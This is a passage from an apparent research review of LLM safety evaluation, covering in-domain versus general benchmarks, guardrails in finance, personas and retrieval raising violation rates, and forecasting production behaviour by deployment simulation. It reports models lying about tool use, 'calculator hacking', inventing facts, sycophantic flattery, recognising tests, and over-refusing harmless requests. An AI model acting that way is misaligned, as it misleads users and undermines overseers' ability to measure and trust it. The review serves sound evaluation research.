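Premise 2 is that the prompts cover the harms the application can produce. Taking prompts from the application seems like the obvious way to satisfy it, and some harms are hard to test for otherwise. Suppose an investor asks a chatbot whether to sell a stock, and the chatbot says yes but adds that it isn't a financial adviser. Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025) that AILuminate, a general safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, accepts financial advice if it comes with a disclaimer. An investment firm may have to count the same reply as a violation, because its recommendations must suit the client and have a reasonable basis.

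An application's own prompts can leave out harms that a general benchmark would cover. For example, a chatbot for investors has an open text box, and some users will type things unrelated to investing.

### Harms that depend on the application

Gehrmann and colleagues list the harms that matter to investment firms, brokers and their technology suppliers. These include revealing information that could move a share price and telling one trader what another has been asking about. Violence, weapons, drugs and self-harm, which make up much of a typical general benchmark, share one category named for the bad headlines they might cause.

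To test whether general-purpose tools detect these harms, the researchers held four red-teaming events on question-answering systems for finance. Annotators labelled 10,400 inputs and 7,340 outputs. The researchers then ran the same data through four guardrails, which are classifiers that flag unsafe text. Developers often also use them as graders. In standard configurations, the best of the four was Llama Guard 3, which caught 22% of the unsafe inputs and 12% of the unsafe outputs. When the researchers added the finance categories to ShieldGemma's instructions, its rates rose to 35% and 25%, but it then also flagged 33% of 649 ordinary business questions.

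Part of this shortfall arises because the finance policy counts off-topic questions as violations, which general filters aren't built to detect. But the guardrails also did badly on the headline category, which they were built to detect. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.34 on that category in the finance data, compared with a reported F1 score of 0.94 on its own test data (F1 combines missed violations and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). The study tested filters rather than chat models, so it provides little evidence about how often chat models misbehave in finance. It does suggest that a developer who writes good finance prompts but grades the replies with a general classifier could miss most of the violations.

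In a hospital, whether an instruction is harmful can depend on who gives it. A doctor can reasonably order "Increase the oxygen on life support machine A", but the same order is dangerous coming from a visitor. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) used instructions of this kind to test how language models control a robot in a simulated patient room. Each model received a description of the room, a list of 11 actions the robot could take, and one of 270 harmful instructions. Another model graded the resulting plan against the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

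The 72 models' violation rates averaged 54.4% and ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%. Most model families refused requests to steal supplies or damage the building more often than requests to ignore an alarm or change a device's settings. A general benchmark is unlikely to contain an instruction to ignore an alarm, and many such requests would be acceptable outside a hospital room.

Nakao and Takemoto found no clear evidence that training a model on medical text makes it safer in medicine. They compared 14 medical models with the general-purpose models they were based on, and the medical version had a lower violation rate in seven pairs. The average difference was 3.4 percentage points in favour of the medical models, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.451). The UltraMedical models were safer than their originals, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. Fourteen pairs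 are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but a developer who picks a medical model still has to test its safety in medicine.

The study has two limitations as evidence for in-domain prompts. It graded action plans, and a model might be more or less careful when it is only chatting. Nakao and Takemoto also did not run a general benchmark on the same 72 models, so a general benchmark might have identified the same models as safe.

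### System prompts, personas and retrieved documents

An application can also change how a model handles requests unrelated to the application's subject. Most developers give the model a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation and often includes a persona. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 25 personas based on psychologists' Big Five personality traits, such as conscientiousness and agreeableness. They gave each persona to four open models and sent about 380 harmful requests, mostly from general benchmarks. They graded the replies with Llama Guard 3.

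Llama-3.1-8B had a violation rate of 3.3% without a persona and an average rate of 17.3% with a persona of about 50 words in the system prompt. The rate was 41.4% for a persona low in conscientiousness. The average across personas also varied with how the developer introduced the persona.

| Model | Persona in system prompt | Persona plus five sample dialogues | Persona by activation steering |
|---|---|---|---|
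| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3% | 5.9% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.6% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |

The sample dialogues were harmless conversations in character, and on Gemma they removed most of the violations. Activation steering pushes a model towards a trait by adding numbers to its internal state instead of changing the prompt. On Llama, a conscientious and agreeable persona had a violation rate of 3.8% when set by the system prompt and 81.8% when set by steering. Developers who use a model through a provider's API usually can't steer it this way, so the system-prompt column is the relevant one for most applications.

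Li and colleagues chose extreme personalities to make the effect easy to see. A bank is unlikely to give its chatbot a psychopathic persona, but a companion app or a game might well want a reckless or narcissistic character. For an ordinary polite assistant, the increase would probably be smaller. When set in the system prompt, the personas ranked similarly from safe to dangerous on all four models, so a developer who has tested a character on one model has some idea of what to expect from another.

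Instructing a model to be safe can do little to reduce violations and can make it refuse harmless requests. Nakao and Takemoto added two reminders to be a responsible AI to the prompts of the 17 models with violation rates above 80%. The average rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. One small medical model, MedGemma 4B, began to refuse almost everything, and its refusal rate on harmless instructions rose from 7.0% to 96.3%.

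Many applications also look up documents relevant to the user's question and give them to the model with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested whether trustworthy documents make the replies safer, using 11 models and 5,592 harmful questions from general benchmarks. For each question, a search program found the five most relevant paragraphs in English Wikipedia, and the researchers told the model to answer only from those paragraphs.

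Llama-3-8B gave unsafe replies to 0.3% of the questions without documents and to 9.2% with them. The unsafe replies also spread from seven of the 16 risk categories to all 16. Harmful passages can't explain most of the increase, because only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer. When every paragraph was safe, the model still gave unsafe replies 7.9% of the time. In some cases it put harmless information to harmful use, for example by turning a passage about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In others it ignored the instruction and drew on its own knowledge. An and colleagues suspect that safety training taught the models to refuse bare questions, and that the models treat summarising sources as a different task.

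Some of the increase could be grader error, since Llama Guard 2 may score replies full of encyclopedia facts differently. The models are also from 2023 and 2024, and the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hardly changed, going from 0.3% without documents to 0.7% with safe ones. Researchers have since built a dedicated test for such systems, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026).

The persona and retrieval results show that the set-up around a model can affect its safety. They are often taken as arguments for in-domain benchmarks, but most or all of the harmful requests in both studies came from general benchmarks, and the researchers changed only the set-up. A developer can test for the same effect by running a general benchmark through the finished application, with its system prompt, persona and documents in place. This would have revealed the increase in Llama-3-8B's unsafe replies without any new prompts,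 but it would not have revealed a breach of the rules on investment advice.

### What a general benchmark adds

A general benchmark is useful for choosing between models because anyone can run the same prompts on all of them. The retrieval study gives some evidence that the choice will carry over to an application. An and colleagues ranked the 11 models from safest to least safe with and without documents, and the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.83, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The main exception was Gemma-7B, which rose from sixth without documents to second with them. This was partly because it was bad at the task, as it also refused 22% of harmless questions when given documents.

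So a developer can often use a general benchmark instead of an in-domain one to shortlist models if the harms in question are common to most applications. The developer still needs an in-domain benchmark to estimate how often the chosen model will fail. For example, a tester who saw only Llama-3-8B's 0.3% would have had no reason to expect the 9.2%.

General benchmarks also cover harms that the developer did not think of or avoided thinking about. Of the 5,898 unsafe inputs in the finance data that Gehrmann and colleagues collected, annotators labelled only 10 as discrimination and 46 as offensive language. The organisers had not targeted those categories, and the participants were reluctant to type such things. A developer who built a benchmark from these inputs would learn almost nothing about how the product handles racist questions, which general benchmarks usually include in large numbers.

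An in-domain benchmark can replace a general one only if something prevents the application from producing the harms that the in-domain benchmark doesn't cover. A narrow purpose doesn't prevent those harms, but a filter that rejects off-topic requests might. The developer can test the filter by sending general prompts to the application and counting how many get through.

### Testing whole applications in Singapore

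Singapore's government has developed the in-domain approach further than most. In *Measuring What Matters: A Framework for Evaluating Safety Risks in Real-World LLM Applications*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) at GovTech, the government's technology agency, advise each organisation to start from published lists of AI risks and keep those that matter for its product. A maker of aircraft parts may care much more about wrong technical answers than about hateful content, while the priorities are reversed for a companion chatbot.

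GovTech's own list has three main parts. "Undesirable content" covers material such as hate, "specialised advice" covers unqualified guidance that people might trust because it comes from the government, and "political content" is included because the civil service has to be impartial. Testers choose from the list to suit the application. For example, they would not run the medical-advice prompts on a biology tutor, because it is supposed to discuss medicine.

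The testers treat the application as a black box, sending prompts to the complete product, including its filters and retrieved documents, and grading the responses. For a pilot on two public chatbots, GovTech wrote 1,600 basic prompts and made another 33,600 by applying attack templates to them. The templates make the prompts harder to refuse, but the larger set covers only the kinds of harm in the original 1,600.

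GovTech often counts a refusal as the safe outcome. In one of its examples, a shop's refund chatbot might be expected to decline a message about self-harm even if it could have given a kind and sensible answer. Counting refusals as safe makes grading easier, but OpenAI would count a bare refusal here as a failure. Two in-domain benchmarks could therefore score the same reply to the same prompt in opposite ways, each correctly under its own policy.

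The researchers report that the pilot revealed risks before release, but their account includes no scores. They warn that application tests should complement the model developers' evaluations, not replace them.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a larger exercise in which the foundation, a non-profit owned by Singapore's media and technology regulator IMDA, paired 17 organisations that had built applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants could design their own tests, and they rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks except to test for harmful content in applications open to the public. They mostly relied on data made for each application, and many added red-teaming or simulated unusual cases.

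They chose specific risks. The maker of a customer-service chatbot for Malaysia worried about offending religious, cultural and racial sensitivities there. The testers of a virtual assistant at Changi Airport measured false refusals by checking which refused requests the assistant should have answered. The testers of a public health chatbot, however, used general content-safety benchmarks. The foundation and IMDA did not ask to see test results, so the pilot is evidence of what practitioners consider worth testing, but not of whether the tests found the right problems. A successor programme has been running since July 2025, according to the OECD.

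IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) treats a public benchmark as sufficient only if it is well designed and representative of the application's context. IMDA recommends AILuminate for content that is harmful or illegal in Western countries, and is developing separate sets for Singapore and for Southeast Asia. It recommends no public benchmark for leaks of private data, because the possible leaks depend on which data the application can reach, or for bias in decisions, because each use has its own definition of fairness.

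### Whether general benchmarks measure one thing

Three studies from 2026 make it doubtful that safety is a single trait in models. If it were, the choice of prompts would matter less, because a very safe model would do well on finance, hospital and general prompts alike, and any decent sample of harmful requests would measure its safety.

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined HELM Safety, a Stanford suite that combines five datasets into one score. Four of the datasets could plausibly measure a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but three of those are saturated, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%. The researchers therefore analysed how 81 models did on 398 prompts from the fourth, HarmBench, which had a pass rate of 67%.

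They used item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. In its simplest form here, the probability that model i passes prompt j is

P = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

where θᵢ is the model's level of the trait, bⱼ is the difficulty of the prompt, aⱼ is how sharply the prompt separates strong models from weak ones, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If refusal is a single trait, one θ per model should be enough to predict which prompts it passes. If it isn't, the predictions will improve when each model has several.

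The researchers fitted both kinds of formula to 80% of the results and predicted the other 20%. They measured the error with log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes and is lower for better predictions. The best formula with one trait scored 0.322, while a formula with separate traits for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text scored 0.258.

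Copyright prompts account for much of the separation between direct and embedded requests, because whether a model reproduces a song lyric depends largely on whether it memorised the lyric. When Stewart and colleagues removed those prompts, separating the two kinds of request still improved the predictions, but only from 0.293 to 0.278. The two traits were also strongly correlated in the main analysis, at 0.785. A model that refuses direct requests will usually refuse embedded ones too, but there are enough exceptions that a developer shouldn't assume it. Requests in a real application often come with a story around them, so embedded requests may be the better guide.

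Combining the traits can also distort comparisons between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated overall ability to refuse still differed on 13 prompts. When the researchers matched the models separately on each type of request, only one difference remained. The audit covers a single benchmark, and models from the same company are hardly independent of one another, but several versions of the analysis supported the conclusion that one number is not enough to describe a model's refusals on HarmBench.

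Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them on safety. They grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured and compared how those in each group ranked the models, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell had done with five safety benchmarks. The rankings agreed for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, but agreement was often weak for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, where some pairs of benchmarks ranked the models in nearly unrelated or even opposite orders.

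Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks were more likely to agree if they scored answers in the same way, for instance with a language model as grader, than if they were meant to measure the same thing. In BBQ, a well-known bias test, the model reads a short passage about two people and has to notice that it doesn't say, for example, which of them is strong. Both prejudiced models and models that reason badly will get this wrong, and the ranking of models by BBQ accuracy resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests.

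Low agreement does not prove the benchmarks are bad. Desai and colleagues note that safety concepts may have many sides, and that some useful scores combine measures that need not correlate. The Apgar score for newborns, for example, adds up five signs, such as pulse and breathing, that nobody expects to measure one trait. A safety score could be legitimate in the same way, provided nobody uses it to predict harms it leaves out.

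Yu and colleagues' review of 210 safety benchmarks weakens the other main argument for general sets, that they include harms the developer didn't think of. They found that 81% test only for known risks with prompts fixed in advance, so a developer who borrows one can cover risks other people have thought of but gets little protection against those nobody has. Only 34% state which risks they leave out, and 68% rely on single exchanges of one prompt and one reply.

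Yu and colleagues also show that giving every category equal weight can be misleading. For each subject, they multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the subject's share of real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 84.8% of sexual ones, so its failure rate on sexual content was about seven times as high. Sexual requests were also more than a hundred times as common in a public collection of real chats. The formula therefore predicts about 900 failures per 100,000 queries for sexual content and about one for self-harm. (The published table has a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its own inputs.) The calculation ignores severity and assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as the benchmark's, which is questionable. The mix of subjects would also be different in a homework helper or a companion app.

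### Implications for a narrow set of prompts

These findings strengthen the case for testing an application's particular harms directly. If two general refusal benchmarks can disagree about which models are safest, neither reliably predicts whether a model will leak a client's trades. Patterns found on general benchmarks may also not hold in an application. In the data from Desai and colleagues, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Nakao and Takemoto found almost no relation between these two refusal rates across the 72 models in the hospital simulation, although the relation was strong within the Claude and Gemini families.

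An in-domain safety score supports claims only about the kinds of harm its prompts cover. Good results on investment-advice prompts are weak evidence that a model will respond safely to suicidal users, because the two behaviors may not depend on a common trait.

An in-domain set can also have the fault that Stewart and colleagues found in HarmBench. Suppose a finance benchmark has 900 off-topic prompts and 100 that try to extract confidential information. If the model handles all the off-topic prompts correctly but leaks information in response to 10 of the others, the overall violation rate is 1%, while the rate on the extraction prompts is 10%. Publishing a rate for each category avoids this problem, though each rate is then based on fewer prompts.

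The audits of general benchmarks concern whether differences between models reflect a single trait, so they do not undermine a violation rate as a description of how one model responded to a set of prompts. If a developer reports that a model leaked confidential information on 10 of 100 prompts, the truth of that report does not depend on how other models behave. Correlations between models also cannot show whether the set has left out a harm. To judge that, someone who knows the product has to compare the prompts with what its users ask, which documents it can read and what it can do.

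A benchmark can use in-domain prompts and still test only single exchanges. Li and colleagues and Desai and colleagues both did this, and GovTech's framework did not yet cover longer conversations. For a companion character, this may miss the most important harms, such as a user's growing dependence over weeks of friendly messages. Yu and colleagues built a small but broader in-domain set on the mental health of American teenagers. In some prompts the teenager states the problem outright, while in others the teenager hints at it, presents it as role-play or reveals it gradually over several messages. The model that graded the replies agreed with an expert on only 77% of 30 sampled items, mostly because it missed implied meaning that the expert had noticed.

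## Whether benchmark results predict behaviour in deployment

Premise 3 is that test conditions and frequencies match those of deployment. This concerns external validity, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes as whether a result generalises beyond the study that produced it. A developer can check it by recording a forecast of a model's behaviour before release and comparing it with the behaviour observed afterwards. Williams and colleagues did this for three releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using random samples of production traffic.

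### How deployment simulation works

The method, which they call deployment simulation, has five steps.

1. The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations, each cut off after a user's message.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in conditions as close to the real product as the developer can manage.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer isn't yet tracking.
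4. The developer fixes the list of categories and the grader's instructions, grades the replies, and records the rate in each category as the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's real replies, and the developer compares the two rates.

Using the same grader before and after release largely cancels its errors, because a grader that flags too many harmless replies will do so both times. A close match therefore shows that the simulation predicts the grader's results in production, though the grader could still be wrong about what the policy forbids.

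Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories, with GPT-5 as the grader. Eleven cover disallowed content such as harassment and sexual material, and most of the other nine cover some form of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a search. The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and revised them in April, after the release, because it had made the simulation more realistic. Nobody on the team looked at the production results until the day after the revision. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are weaker evidence because they were made retrospectively.

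Across the three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for something that happens in 10 of 100,000 replies would be about 15 or 7. The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some categories are always far more common than others, so a forecast that assumed no change between models would probably correlate highly too.

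### Comparison with hard cases

Predicting the direction of change is a harder test for a forecast. Williams and colleagues compared simulation with OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, whose prompts come from conversations that earlier models handled badly. Nine categories over three releases gave 27 comparisons, and in 13 of them the production rate rose or fell at least 1.5-fold. Simulation predicted the direction in 12 of those 13 (92%), while the Production Benchmarks predicted it in 7 (54%), little better than chance.

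Three of the six large changes that the hard cases missed were in extremism. Every model had a perfect score on the extremism set, so the set could not predict the direction of change, while the production rate varied between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000 replies. Excluding extremism, simulation got 9 of 10 large changes right and the hard cases got 7. On the 14 smaller changes, the hard cases did marginally better, with 9 correct against 8. The case for simulation therefore depends on a small number of large changes, although simulation also got right every large change that the hard cases got right.

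Simulation also gives a rate directly, whereas a hard-case score has to be converted into one. Williams and colleagues did this by fitting a line for each category to data from three earlier models, relating the log of the hard-case violation rate to the log of the production rate. They then used each line to estimate GPT-5.4's production rate from its hard-case score. The last three columns of the table give rates per 100,000 replies.

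| Category | GPT-5.4's violation rate on hard cases | Estimate from hard cases | Simulation forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 12.1 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 6.6 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
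| Self-harm | 1.3% | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |

Simulation's forecasts were closer to the outcomes than those based on hard cases in six of the nine categories. The overall difference is just statistically significant (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues don't count the result as confirmatory because they corrected a mistake in the hard-case estimates after seeing the outcomes. The hard cases were also at a disadvantage because a line through three points is a poor basis for any forecast. Simulation's forecasts were too low in six of the nine categories, which is worse for a safety decision than being too high.

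### Why a good stress test can be a bad forecast

GPT-5.4 broke the policy in 16.9% of the hard conversations about graphic violence and in 6.7% of those about sexual content. In production, however, sexual-content violations were eight times as common as graphic-violence violations. Presumably far more users ask for sexual material, and a set of hard cases does not measure how often users make each kind of request.

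A large improvement on a benchmark can accompany a much smaller one in production. In the category of non-violent wrongdoing, which covers help with crimes such as fraud, GPT-5.2 failed 7.7% of the hard cases and GPT-5.4 failed none, yet the production rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000. One likely reason is that evaluators choose hard cases because earlier models failed them. If an old model fails in 100 of a million conversations and a new model fails in a different 100, the new model would get a perfect score on a set made from the first 100, although users would get as many bad replies as before. The failures of real models overlap more than this, but some of a new model's failures will always be missing from a set collected from its predecessors.

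The hard-case score can still be a good measure of performance under stress. GPT-5.4 handled those requests better than GPT-5.2, which may be what the developer most needs to know when a harm is severe but rare.

### Where simulation did badly

Overall, simulation predicted no better than assuming that each category's rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The scoring rule gives most weight to common behaviours, and simulation did badly on the most common one, which was presenting made-up facts as true. It forecast a rate of 127 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 322, and GPT-5.2's had been 268.

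The rate at which the model lied about its tools rose from 65 to 207. Simulation had forecast 198, but a developer who relied on the previous model's rate would have had no warning of the increase.

Williams and colleagues emphasise that simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, compared with 3 of the other 9. This pattern is partly automatic, because a forecast of no change must do badly where the rate changed a lot. Developers also don't know before release which categories those will be. It might be sensible to use the last model's rate unless simulation indicates a large change, though the study did not test this.

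The largest forecasting error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browsing tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. A retrospective audit of simulated replies showed that OpenAI could have found the behaviour before releasing GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. But simulation badly underestimated how often it would occur in GPT-5.4. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a much better estimate.

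A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because users send different prompts by the time the new model is released. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Because the prompts were the real ones, any difference between the simulated and real replies had to come from the environment or from chance. They measured the effect of changed prompts by comparing these simulated replies with GPT-5.4's replies to the older GPT-5.2 conversations. The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

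This is encouraging because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what people will ask. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was generating replies through a different system from the one that serves real users. OpenAI has since corrected this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports a similar check using GPT-5.5, with a median environment error of 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour.

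That check covers only one of the two sources of error. OpenAI also published forecasts for GPT-5.5 before its release, but then changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare the forecasts with the outcome. That release therefore lacked the fifth step, which would have shown how far to trust the published numbers.

Even a perfect simulation of last month's traffic may not accurately predict future rates, because rates change during deployment. In the typical category, they varied more between weeks of a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. Some of that variation arises because OpenAI changes the system prompt and other settings while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues used long periods of past traffic and concluded that using only the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

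### Applications that use tools

The environment is hardest to reproduce when the model acts as well as talks. A shopping agent's next step depends on what a website returns, and an unreleased model can't safely place real orders during a test. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees.

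Researchers measured realism by showing a judge model the real continuation of a task beside a simulated one and asking which was real. The judge chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator. This rose to 49.5% when the simulator could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. A perfect imitation would score 50%. A small developer may not have kept such records.

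### Forecasts from public conversations

Most outside evaluators have no access to a company's logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) of OpenAI tested whether these evaluators could use WildChat instead, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users agreed to share the conversations in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of them, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in OpenAI's production data.

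The estimates were rough but informative. For the three models that Williams and colleagues analysed, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent production data. Across all five models, 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An error that large could make a rate of 5 per 100,000 look like 50 per 100,000, but it would not hide the difference between one reply in 100 and one in 100,000. The estimates also identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For GPT-5.1, the method reproduced calculator hacking at close to its real rate, although the original conversations came from models that had never done it.

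WildChat did much worse on six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. They report that errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with the average 3.6-fold error they give for misaligned behaviour in general, since that group has eight categories and includes all six of these. A few extreme errors may dominate the larger figure. Short chats from 2023 are a poor substitute for the long, tool-filled sessions in which these behaviours tend to arise.

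Outsiders also usually can't see the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error roughly tripled for one category, concealed uncertainty, because doubts expressed in the reasoning can't be detected from a confident answer alone.

WildChat gives outsiders a common set of realistic prompts for comparing companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 of these prompts on 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag replies it considered misaligned. They didn't give it a policy because the companies' policies differ. The resulting ranking was close to one from Petri, an automated auditing tool made by Anthropic. GPT-5.4 might favour other OpenAI models. Using o3 as the grader hardly changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out such bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

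Another drawback of using WildChat for an in-domain benchmark is that it reflects what people ask a general chatbot. About two thirds of the sampled conversations also contain at most two user messages. An evaluator of a homework helper could select the conversations about schoolwork, but they might not resemble what students send to a product made for them.

### Whether models recognise the test

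A forecast will also fail if the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues measured recognition in GPT-5.2 by giving its conversations to a separate copy of the model and asking whether each was a test or real use. The copy labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It gave the same label to between 98.9% and 100% of the conversations in each group of traditional tests.

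The researchers also searched the model's private reasoning. Mentions of being in an alignment test appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of conversations in the two groups of alignment tests. Reasoning about graders or oversight of any kind appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 0.84% to 76% of the traditional tests. On all these measures, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones.

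The traditional tests in this comparison were coding tasks, mathematics questions and scenarios designed to tempt a model to cheat or deceive. The separate copy recognised them mostly by obvious signs, such as an exam-like format or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Prompts from a health or shopping assistant would not have these features, so the near-perfect recognition rate probably overstates the problem for in-domain benchmarks. OpenAI says tests drawn from production traffic largely avoid this problem. A hard-case set may therefore look real to the model even though its frequencies are wrong. Prompts that a developer invents carry a greater risk of being recognised, and the study did not test any written for a chat application.

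OpenAI has found that models' recognition of tests has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, though recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Models also seem to recognise tests more often as training progresses. A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that the rate of recognition rose from 2% in an early version of one model to 20.6% in a late version from the same training run.

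Simulation may also be losing some of its advantage. When OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The comparison with the original traffic is imperfect because that traffic came from a mixture of models. Astra also received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, while Sol received 73. Test awareness does not seem to explain this difference, since Astra still had about 57% fewer flags when OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed awareness.

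That check works only if a model's suspicion of being tested appears in what it writes. In separate tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, Astra's output mentioned being tested in about half of the runs at the highest reasoning setting. Because of this and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence either way.

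### Sycophancy in GPT-4o and GPT-5

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and four days later began withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

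Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of prompts, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users. None of the tests OpenAI used for release decisions measured sycophancy.

The A/B test came close to satisfying premise 3, since real users sent their own messages to the real product. It missed the problem because it measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like flattery. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training, and believes this helped make the model more sycophantic. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating, so it was poorly suited to detecting the harm. Representative traffic is of little use without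 a grader that measures the right behaviour. The audit step in deployment simulation is meant to find behaviours that nobody thought to measure, but so far the only published evidence that it works is one case, calculator hacking.

By the time of GPT-5, OpenAI had a sycophancy test. The model's score on the test's fixed set of prompts improved by 64%, close to the falls in the prevalence of sycophancy in early A/B tests, which were 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The agreement is closer than one might expect, because the test scores how sycophantic the replies are to messages that could provoke a bad reply, while prevalence is measured on a random sample of all replies.

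This is good evidence that a fixed set can predict a relative improvement when it measures the right thing, but it won't always do so. For replies about psychosis and mania, OpenAI's hard cases showed a much larger improvement than it estimated for production. OpenAI also gave no absolute figure for sycophancy in production, so outsiders can't tell how many flattering replies remained after the 69% fall.

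### Failures too rare to sample

Any sample of past traffic is too small to measure failures below a certain rate. OpenAI puts that rate at about one in 200,000 messages for its simulations. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of a million conversations. In a product with 10 million conversations a day, that failure would occur once a day on average.

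Finding a new kind of failure takes more cases than measuring a known one. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 production conversations for GPT-5.4 and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They calculate that this rules out any new kind that occurs more than about once in 35,000 replies, but only if the audit detects every kind that appears at least ten times.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the risk of rarer violations by getting more information out of each prompt. A model that refuses a request once may comply on the thousandth attempt, so each prompt has some probability of producing the harmful behaviour. The usual bound on unseen violations treats each prompt only as a pass or a fail. A test set with no violations can still contain some prompts with a probability of one in a thousand and others with a probability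 of one in a hundred. The method uses the pattern in the highest probabilities among the tested prompts to predict the highest probability in a much larger set.

It converts each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which increases with p. If ψₙ is the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, then for large n the scores lie roughly on a straight line:

log(1/n) = aψₙ + b

Jones and colleagues estimate a and b from the ten highest-scoring prompts in the test set and extend the line to larger n. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 0.001, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.01. Between these two points, −log p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. On the straight line, each further tenfold increase in n lowers it by a third again. The forecast p is then about 0.05 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and about 0.13 for the riskiest in 100,000. A developer who had tested only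 1,000 prompts, and perhaps seen no violation, could therefore expect users' first 100,000 prompts to include one that produces a violation about one time in eight.

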